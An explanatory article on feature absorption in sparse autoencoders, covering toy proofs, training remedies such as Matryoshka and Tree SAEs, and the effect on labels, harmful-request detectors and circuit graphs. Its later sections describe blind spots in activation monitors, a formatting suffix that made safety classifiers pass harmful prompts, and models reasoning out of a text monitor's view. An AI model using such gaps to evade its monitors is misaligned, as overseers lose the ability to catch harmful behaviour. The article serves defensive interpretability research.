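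With the rates from the first toy model, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, both at strength 1. In the first SAE, the general latent's energy is 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from inputs that contain the child. φ is therefore 0.05/0.25, or 20%, which is the share of the parent's inputs that the absorbed latent misses.

The proof covers only these four latents. In a full SAE, thousands of others share the same energy, and the assignment may no longer isolate the absorbed share. The comparison also requires an SAE in which the general latent is intact. If both SAEs have absorbed "short", their results will match and the comparison will not reveal the gap.

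### Revising labels with counterexamples

An input that fits a label but does not activate the latent is a counterexample to the label. Some newer labelling systems look for such inputs and use them to improve the label. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several labels for a latent, tests them on the SAE and refines them over repeated rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead uses activations as feedback to train the model that writes the labels.

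Two examples from *SAEExplainer* show how much this can change a label. Neuronpedia's label for latent 1943 described instructions for web development, but texts written from that label did not activate the latent. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its typical identifiers, and texts written from it activated the latent strongly. Latent 31936 had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

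In both cases the old label was far too broad, and narrowing it was correct. For latent 6510, the same procedure would probably add an exception for "short", which would hide the absorption. A system with access only to activations cannot distinguish an overly broad label from absorption, so the check for absorption should come before the revision.

Feedback from written texts can also make a label too narrow. The label "the word 'snake'" would pass the test for latent 6510 if every text containing "snake" activated it, although the latent responds to many other words. A revised label therefore also has to account for the texts that activate the latent. Even then, the result depends on which texts are tested. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a language model wrote a rule for a latent associated with the letter B. The rule scored 0.93 on a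 held-out sample, but its F1 score over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The latent also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to track a B near the start of a token.

*DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automated labelling, distinguishes problems in the SAE from problems in the labels. If a latent fires on a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern, the problem is in the SAE, and rewording the label cannot fix it. Rewording can help with an absorbed latent such as 6510 if the label states separately what the latent adds to the reconstruction and which inputs make it fire.

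## Training methods meant to prevent absorption

Making an SAE narrower or less sparse reduces absorption but increases hedging or false alarms. Neither change removes the cause, because the loss still rewards sparsity. The proof by Chanin and colleagues therefore still applies, and the absorbed encoding of "short" still gives a lower loss. According to Bussmann and colleagues, the usual advice is to train SAEs of several widths and evaluate each one. This takes a lot of compute and may not produce a single SAE in which both "female words" and "Lily" are intact.

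Most proposed remedies therefore change the SAE's architecture or its loss.

### Tied encoder and decoder weights

Absorption requires the parent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, because the encoder subtracts the child's direction and the decoder does not. A tied SAE uses the same vector for both, which rules out absorption. Early SAEs for language models had tied weights, but the design became less popular after Anthropic stopped using it in 2023.

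The closest a tied SAE can come to the absorbed solution is to rotate both latents. The parent's latent then points along f₁ − δf₂ and the child's along f₂ + δf₁, each scaled to length 1. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the reconstruction remains perfect, but the child's latent now also fires when the parent is present alone. The average L1 cost is:

(2p₁₁ + p₁₀(1 + δ)) / √(1 + δ²)

With the rates from the first toy model (p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20), this is 0.30 at δ = 0 and 0.35 at δ = 1, so keeping the latents separate gives the lower value. But if the child accompanies the parent more than about 41% of the time, the fully rotated solution gives a lower value than the separate one. Even then, a small rotation always raises the value, so training that starts close to the correct solution should stay there.

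Tying the weights solved absorption in the four-feature toy model and also helped when there were more latents than features. Given eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE learned an extra latent for two of the features occurring together. A tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents unused.

Tying failed to prevent absorption in a test where the SAE had fewer latents than there were features, as is almost certainly true of SAEs for language models. The test used 20 perpendicular features and five latents. When the features were independent, the tied SAE recovered the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The experimenters then made a weaker feature, which had no latent of its own, the parent of two of those five. Each child's latent absorbed part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction.

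These mixed latents fired strongly on their own feature and weakly when the parent was present alone. With an added loss term that pushed each latent's direction away from inputs on which it fired weakly, the SAE recovered the true features. In another test, where the parent was the strongest feature, the same term produced clean latents for other features but none for the parent.

Tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had similar problems. The extra loss term has not worked well on real models either, possibly because strong and weak activations are harder to separate in those models.

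### How Matryoshka SAEs work

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE. The difference is that its latents have a fixed order, and the loss is a sum over several prefixes of that order:

L = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λS(zₘ))

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and zₘ contains their activations. The largest m equals the full width. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents directly, so the loss omits the penalty S.

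For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Suppose that "female words" is latent 200 and "Lily" is latent 20,000. The three smallest prefixes contain the first latent but not the second. If the "female words" latent did not fire on "Lily", those prefixes would have to reconstruct the name without it, and the error would count three times. The "Lily" latent appears only in the two largest prefixes, where the "female words" latent already supplies the general direction.

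The algebra from the proof shows how this changes the incentive. Take one prefix that contains only the parent's latent and another that contains both latents. The larger prefix still reconstructs everything perfectly at any δ. In the smaller one, the squared error when both features are present is 1 + δ², because the child's direction is missing along with a share δ of the parent's. The part of the total loss that depends on δ is:

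p₁₁δ² − 2λp₁₁δ

This is lowest at δ = λ, for any λ up to 1. In an ordinary SAE, any positive penalty makes complete absorption optimal, whereas here the optimal amount at λ = 0.1 is only a tenth of complete absorption.

### Results on toy data, children's stories and Gemma

Nabeshima and Bussmann began work on the Matryoshka SAE separately and later published it together. Nabeshima first tried it on artificial features arranged in a tree, with as many latents as features. In an ordinary SAE, the latents for parent features stopped firing when their child features were present. In most runs of the Matryoshka SAE, every latent fired whenever its feature was present, though in some runs a latent or two converged on the wrong direction.

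On the TinyStories model, Nabeshima compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30. One latent in the Matryoshka SAE had activations that correlated at 0.98 with those of the original "female words" latent from the 300-latent SAE. The closest latent in the ordinary SAE was the one for "she". Matryoshka SAEs also matched the latents of small SAEs better on average in most parts of the model. The exceptions were before the first block and at the output of the first attention layer.

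This comparison somewhat favours the Matryoshka design because the reference latents come from small SAEs, and the early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are trained to work as small SAEs. Their latents should therefore show some resemblance even if small SAEs do not find the model's own features. Nabeshima also saw a few apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, although they seemed rarer.

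Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs in the first-letter test on Gemma 2 2B, which is a more independent test. Bussmann and colleagues also found that, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE split each letter among three.

They ran other tests from SAEBench as well:

- In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns from data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always coincide. The experimenters ablate the latents for the unwanted property and check whether the classifier now relies on the other one.
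- In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents for one class and check that only the probe for that class gets worse.
- In sparse probing, they look for the single latent that best identifies a known property of a text, using 35 tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news.

Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six other designs on the first two tests. On sparse probing, they were the best at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0. They did not have this advantage on small models trained only on chess or Othello games. There, different designs recovered the board state about equally well at low L0, and Matryoshka did somewhat worse at high L0.

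### Costs of the nested loss

With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was also slightly worse at the same L0. On TinyStories, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE 40% of its size.

However, comparing reconstruction at equal L0 is not entirely fair to designs that remove absorption. Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents, so at the same L0 an SAE without it has fewer left for the rest of the input and will probably reconstruct it less accurately. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, both designs worsened the model's predictions by about the same amount at the larger L0 values.

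The number and weight of the prefixes affect how much absorption remains. With three prefixes instead of five, the model's predictions were better preserved but absorption was higher. With ten, absorption was slightly lower, but the predictions and label scores were much worse. Weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it added also brought the predictions close to those for BatchTopK, but increased absorption.

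Nested prefixes can prevent absorption only if some prefix contains the parent's latent without the child's. In the Gemma SAE, the last group has 34,816 latents, more than half of the total. If the parent's and child's latents are both in that group, every prefix includes both or neither, so the loss does no more to prevent absorption than an ordinary SAE's loss.

Training could also put the latents in the wrong order, with a child feature's latent before its parent's. Suppose the parent is present on 30% of inputs at a strength of 2, and the child on 15% at a strength of 10. Leaving out the parent adds an average squared error of 0.3 × 2² = 1.2, while leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. Including the child reduces a small prefix's error more, so the child's latent may come first and absorb the parent's direction. It is unclear whether language models contain many such pairs.

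### Trading absorption for hedging

The smallest prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is a very narrow SAE, so it is subject to the hedging seen in narrow SAEs. In Nabeshima's toy model, the parent latents' decoder directions contained a little of their children's directions, and the parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child feature was present. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

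This is often a worthwhile tradeoff for labeling. A "female words" latent that includes part of the "Lily" feature still fires on every female word, so its label has no gap. But ablating that latent would also remove part of the model's representation of Lily, which the label does not mention.

The two problems affect the parent's encoder in opposite ways. Hedging adds some of the child's direction and absorption subtracts it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose giving each prefix its own weight βₘ, so that the two effects cancel:

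L = Σₘ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λS(zₘ))

If every weight is 1, this is a standard Matryoshka SAE. If every weight except the last is zero, it is an ordinary SAE.

They tested the idea on a parent feature present on 25% of inputs, with three children that were each present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner prefix contained only the parent's latent. Training on the full SAE alone led to absorption, and an overwhelming weight on the inner prefix led to hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE was nearly perfect. They started each run from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which weights keep an SAE at that solution, but not whether training would reach it.

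A single weight can't balance children of very different frequencies. When the three children were present 2%, 20% and 50% of the time that the parent was, the best weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent's latent slightly hedged the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest one.

The researchers then trained balanced SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full SAE had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one, so a fraction of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Over ten training runs per setting, SAEs with a fraction of around 0.75 did better than both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. They still scored well on absorption.

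Scores on spurious correlation removal, however, improved with higher fractions. This metric should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They suggest that separate weights for individual latents might work better than one weight per prefix, but they did not test this.

### Tree SAE

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not record which ones are parents of which. *Tree SAE* (May 2026) describes a design that assigns each latent either to a parent in an earlier layer of the tree or to the root. A child's latent can fire only if its parent's latent does:

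z*(child) = z(child) if the parent's latent fires, and 0 otherwise

The tree constraint enforces activation coverage, a condition that fully absorbed pairs don't meet. If "short" is a child of "starts with S" in the tree, it can fire only when its parent fires.

Activation coverage alone would allow unrelated pairs, so the design adds a reconstruction condition that requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the child's concept. To encourage this, the loss sums reconstruction errors, each computed from all layers up to a certain depth, much like the prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE. The parent then has to reconstruct part of the child's concept in the terms that exclude the child's latent.

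The rule still allows absorption in two ways. First, the parent's latent only has to be above zero, so partial absorption is possible. Second, the rule applies only to assigned pairs. If the "short" latent has a different parent or is attached directly to the root, it can fire without the "starts with S" latent, and only the layered loss discourages absorption of the letter.

Assigning children to the wrong parents can also waste latents, because a child rarely learns anything if its parent seldom fires. The algorithm therefore periodically moves inactive children to parents with a large accumulated error. In one test, the share of dead latents was close to zero in every layer with this reassignment, but 8% in the third layer without it. The SAEs in the main comparison used a different setting that improved reconstruction but left more dead latents, which the paper lists as a limitation.

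The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption scores, and both absorbed clearly less than TopK. The tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the other two. It had less absorption than Matryoshka with about 6,000 latents, but the two were roughly equal with 49,000.

So far, the main reasons to prefer the tree design over Matryoshka are its reconstruction and explicit hierarchy, more than its effect on absorption. The results also conflict with those of Dalili and Mahdavi, who found more first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs on the same language model. They used layer 7, an L0 of 120 and a different version of the score. The benefit of nesting may depend on these choices, at least in GPT-2 small.

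### Orthogonality penalties

After complete absorption, the child's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's in the toy model. A penalty on overlapping decoder directions might therefore prevent it. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) trains TopK SAEs with a penalty of this kind:

L = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

The sum covers every pair of decoder directions. The main aim is to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others, not to fix absorption.

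In the toy model, the absorbed pair would add 0.71², or 0.5, to the sum, and a separate pair would add nothing. The overlap between latents 6510 and 1085 is probably only about 0.07, which would add 0.005. A penalty strong enough to remove an overlap this small would also force apart features that must overlap under superposition. The failure of tied weights is another reason to doubt the penalty, because all five latents in that test, including the two mixed ones, were already perpendicular to one another.

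*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) compares encoders with decoders instead. Its penalty pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder direction of every other, mainly to avoid duplicates such as several latents for "dog". In the toy model, the penalty would be the same for an absorbed pair of top-level latents as for a correct pair, so it would not detect absorption. This is because, at every δ, the parent's encoder is perpendicular to the child's decoder and the child's encoder is perpendicular to the parent's decoder. The design also penalises the reconstruction error of the top-level latents on their own, and this term is more likely to help, for the same reason as in a Matryoshka SAE.

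### Other recent designs

Not every design built for hierarchies reduces absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and selects the next to fit the remainder. In *Tree SAE*'s comparison, this design had the best reconstruction but considerably more absorption than TopK. One likely reason is that a latent pointing along the sum of parent and child reconstructs the whole input in the first step, leaving nothing for the parent's latent to reconstruct.

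Other methods keep the architecture and change the training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) randomly replaces some input tokens with a fixed string such as "..." to disrupt co-occurrence patterns. This consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and improved other benchmark scores. Why it works is less obvious for first-letter features than for features that depend on context, because masking "short" removes both the word and its first letter, so the child feature still never appears without its parent.

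The penalty in *C²R* did not change the score for facts about cities and people, but it gave the lowest first-letter absorption in the paper's own comparisons, including on a model with 8 billion parameters. The absorption result held across several training runs and two training datasets. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAEs also reduced absorption in most comparisons.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to preserve general latents by reusing them. They train a Matryoshka SAE, measure how much each latent in its smallest prefix affects the model's next-token predictions, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They freeze the encoder directions of these latents and retrain the rest of the SAE from scratch. After seven cycles, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

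New SAEs built around this core had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Freezing may contribute, since a fixed encoder direction can't learn new exceptions for child features. The core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, which makes the comparison less direct, but SAEs without the exemption showed similar trends. Finding the core takes several full training runs, but later SAEs that reuse it take no more compute to train than a standard one.

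### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to its *Gemma Scope* page, Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training to help SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

At least one major open release now uses Matryoshka training, and many of the labels that people browse belong to Matryoshka latents. The stated reason for the change is broader than absorption, and the improvement on Gemma 2 may not carry over to other models. Further remedies may come from other groups, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

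### Whether less absorption means more reliable labels

A better absorption score should mean that general latents miss fewer of the inputs their labels cover, but label scores do not confirm this. Bussmann and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score labels for 1,000 latents from each SAE, and Matryoshka did about as well as BatchTopK, despite having roughly a tenth of the absorption. Tests of this kind rarely include the inputs that a latent misses, so the scores would probably be similar even if the labels had become much more reliable.

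Sparse probing is somewhat better evidence, since it includes inputs on which a latent should fire but doesn't. The Matryoshka SAEs' higher scores suggest that they more often contain a good detector for a known concept. However, the test uses the correct answers to choose the latent and ignores its label, so someone who searched for the concept by label might choose a different latent.

Reducing absorption can also make other latents harder to describe. Martin-Linares and Ling's SAEs had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs, but their latents' label scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. Using ten prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. A label score mainly reflects whether the label fits the inputs that activate the latent, so these SAEs may have gained recall in their general latents and lost precision elsewhere.

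The first-letter score also doesn't cover every kind of gap. Tian and colleagues found that latents in wider Matryoshka SAEs fired on fewer texts resembling their activating examples, as in other designs. A low absorption score is good evidence that the "starts with S" latent loses few words to absorption. It is only weak evidence that a "deception" latent in the same SAE has a smaller gap, so anyone relying on that label would still have to test the latent on texts that contain deception.

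## What the gaps cost in detection and circuit analysis

Suppose that a company blocks every request on which a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires. In a test on 1,000 harmful requests, the latent fires on 950, so its recall is 95%. The other 50 all ask for phishing emails, because a "phishing" latent has absorbed the general direction. (These counts are invented.)

The problem is worse than the 5% miss rate suggests, because the latent misses every phishing request. If someone sent ten phishing requests, it would miss all ten, whereas if its misses were random, it would almost certainly catch at least one. If phishing grew to 40% of harmful requests, the latent's recall would fall to 60%. Readers couldn't predict this gap from the label, since phishing is plainly harmful.

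Monitors that read activations are also becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves less of the reasoning visible to a monitor that reads only text.

### Single latents compared with probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested latents as detectors of harmful requests, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training), and harmless ones. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but set a harmless task, such as counting its words. To test whether the detectors would generalise, the researchers used another 3,850 prompts from different sources and with different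 jailbreaks.

Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on new kinds. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A probe over about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

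Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known flaw of SAEs but do not say it caused these results. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or that the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Absorption would be one way of learning a concept badly. The SAEs may also represent coincidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real signal.

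In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, trained a probe on up to 128 of them, and compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

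A method was chosen for each task using validation data, and its AUC was then measured on separate test data, to avoid favouring SAEs by picking the best result afterwards. SAE probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them among the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some training labels were wrong.

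SAE probes also tended to generalise less well than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English. After the researchers translated the prompts into French, the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

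That is a clear gap in the label, but absorption may not be the cause. The SAE could have separate latents for different languages, or the latent could represent only the English phrase. To show absorption, the researchers would have to find a French-specific latent that carries the general "living room" direction. In their main text, they cite the work on absorption but do not attribute the weak results to it.

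Their comparison of SAE designs suggests that absorption was not the main limit on probe performance. They tested probes over 16 latents on eight designs, including Matryoshka. Absorption differed greatly between designs, but the newer ones scored only slightly higher, and the trend was not statistically significant. A probe over 16 latents can make up for some absorption, so this is weaker evidence about single latents.

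### Combining several latents

Absorption moves a concept to another latent without removing it from the SAE. In the toy model, the parent's true strength is:

parent's latent + δ × child's latent

This equals 1 whether the parent appears alone or with its child, so a classifier that adds the latents with the right weights detects the parent perfectly, no matter how much the child's latent has absorbed.

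But the classifier has to learn the child latent's weight from examples. If the training data contain no phishing, nothing in training will increase the weight on the "phishing" latent, and the classifier will miss phishing later. A probe on the original activations can learn the general direction from other harmful requests, and phishing requests contain that direction too. Absorption could therefore make SAE probes do well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern, but their other explanations could also account for it.

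In the same study, a probe trained on reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. Absorption should not cause this loss, because the absorbed direction is still in the reconstruction. More likely, the SAEs lost some of the information.

The best results for combined latents come from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They recorded each latent's highest activation in the prompt, then trained a logistic regression on these values, with a penalty that favours using few latents. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, this classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one trained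 on the original activations.

So a combination of latents can generalise across languages even though the single "living room" latent did not. The SAE had an advantage because its training mixture was 90% biology data. On prompts written by people, the original activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not discuss absorption.

Kantamneni and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of SAE probes to a weak baseline. Taking the maximum over a prompt suits latents but works poorly for the raw numbers in an activation, which have no individual meaning. SAE probes beat probes on the last token's activation in 2.2% of comparisons when both used only the last token, and in 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% against a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. *Investigating task-specific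 prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) agrees with Bricken and colleagues that probes on the maximum activations of latents outperform probes on raw activations.

A classifier over many latents needs labelled examples, and a developer who has them can also train a probe directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes such probes for detecting when a model cheats on its task. A single labelled latent is appealing mainly because it needs no labelled examples, but without them a developer can't tell which subtypes it misses.

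### Missing and duplicated steps in circuit graphs

Circuit analysis traces the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but its latents predict the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from the blocks' inputs. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active latents and whose connections show how much each node contributes to later ones.

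Absorption can remove a general step from such a graph. If someone asks for the first letter of "short", the graph may lead straight from a "short" latent to the answer "S", because the "starts with S" latent does not fire and so does not appear. The graph for "snake" may still include that general latent, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model finds the first letter of each word in a different way.

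The extra length appears when researchers combine prompts or study the connections that hold across all of them. Suppose a later latent in the toy model responds to the parent's direction, f₁. Its connection to the parent's latent has strength f₁·f₁ = 1, and its connection to a child's latent has strength f₁·(f₂ + δf₁) = δ. Without absorption, δ is zero, so the later latent connects only to the parent's latent. If 50 children have absorbed the parent, it has 51 connections instead of one.

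In their discussion of features at the wrong level of abstraction, Ameisen and colleagues say that absorption leaves holes in general latents, producing features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents became less general as the transcoder grew. They present this as an example of feature splitting, but without a check of the decoder directions, it does not show how much absorption there was.

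They dealt with this by grouping latents with related meanings into "supernodes" by hand. They found this helpful but laborious, and think it probably loses information. It also makes circuits harder to compare, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Absorption makes the grouping itself harder, because someone reading the label "the word 'short'" would have no reason to put that latent in a "starts with S" group. A smaller transcoder might have more general latents, but it would capture less of what the model does.

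Simplifying the graph can also hide a concept that is split across several latents. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine in ten nodes. If ten specific latents each carry 1% of that influence, all ten could be removed, while a single general latent carrying 10% would probably remain.

To find latents that are missing because they are inactive, the researchers suggest comparing pairs of similar prompts. They meant this for cases where the model itself suppresses a latent, such as a "can't answer" latent that turns off when a question mentions a famous person. The comparison would also reveal that "starts with S" fires on "snake" but not on "short". It would not show whether the model or the transcoder is responsible for the difference, so the analyst would still need an ablation.

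Simple arithmetic avoids much of this uncertainty because researchers can test every combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues did so and found mistakes in labels they had written from examples. They had thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusals.

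### Labelling neurons instead

Labelling the model's own neurons requires no learned dictionary, so there is no SAE sparsity penalty to create the gaps. A neuron can still fail to fire on inputs that fit its label, as Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, but in that case the label is wrong. Arora and colleagues have built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues had expected graphs of raw neurons to be informative.

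Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- In a detection test, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- In a simulation test, a model predicted activations token by token where the neuron fires strongly. These predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
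- In a synthesis test, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

None of these figures measures recall. The detection test relies on random text, so it has the same weakness as the detection test for latents. Writing one text that strongly activates a neuron does not show that most texts matching the description would. Simulation can penalise a description for predicting activity that does not occur, but only on the simulated tokens.

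Neurons also lack the clear division between active and inactive that latents have. Tigges and colleagues found that the strongest activations matter most. In the one model they tested, keeping only the top 7.8% of activations in the parts they studied raised the loss by just 2.9%. But for the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest, so circuits of neurons may be less compact in Gemma 3.

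A neuron's label can also omit what the neuron adds to the model's output, much as the label "the word 'short'" omits the word's first letter. In Shone and Dunlap's example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore examine a neuron's output as well as the texts that activate it.

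*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the neurons' descriptions, activating passages and outputs, without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a better test for gaps than detection against random text, because harmful texts that a neuron misses count against it. However, it doesn't measure how accurate each neuron's description is.

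### Uses that tolerate gaps

A latent that misses some matching inputs can still be useful if people use it to find possible patterns and then check them. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their detectors. They would probably still have noticed the pattern if the latent had missed a fifth of the questions.

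Bricken and colleagues made a similar discovery about their classifiers for biological weapons. A latent for academic formatting instructions was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three datasets, mostly harmless ones. They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for a 150-word abstract, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use latents, then rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. The experiment confirmed the weakness directly, so it did not matter whether the latent fired on every formatting instruction.

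Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that AI-written texts in a dataset were more likely to end with a full stop than human-written ones. They could also have found this by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and seeing where it was most active.

Gaps matter more when a search finds nothing. Suppose researchers find that a "deception" latent fires equally often in two datasets. One dataset may still contain many more white lies if another latent has absorbed them. The researchers would have to search for white lies directly before concluding that the datasets contain equal amounts of deception.
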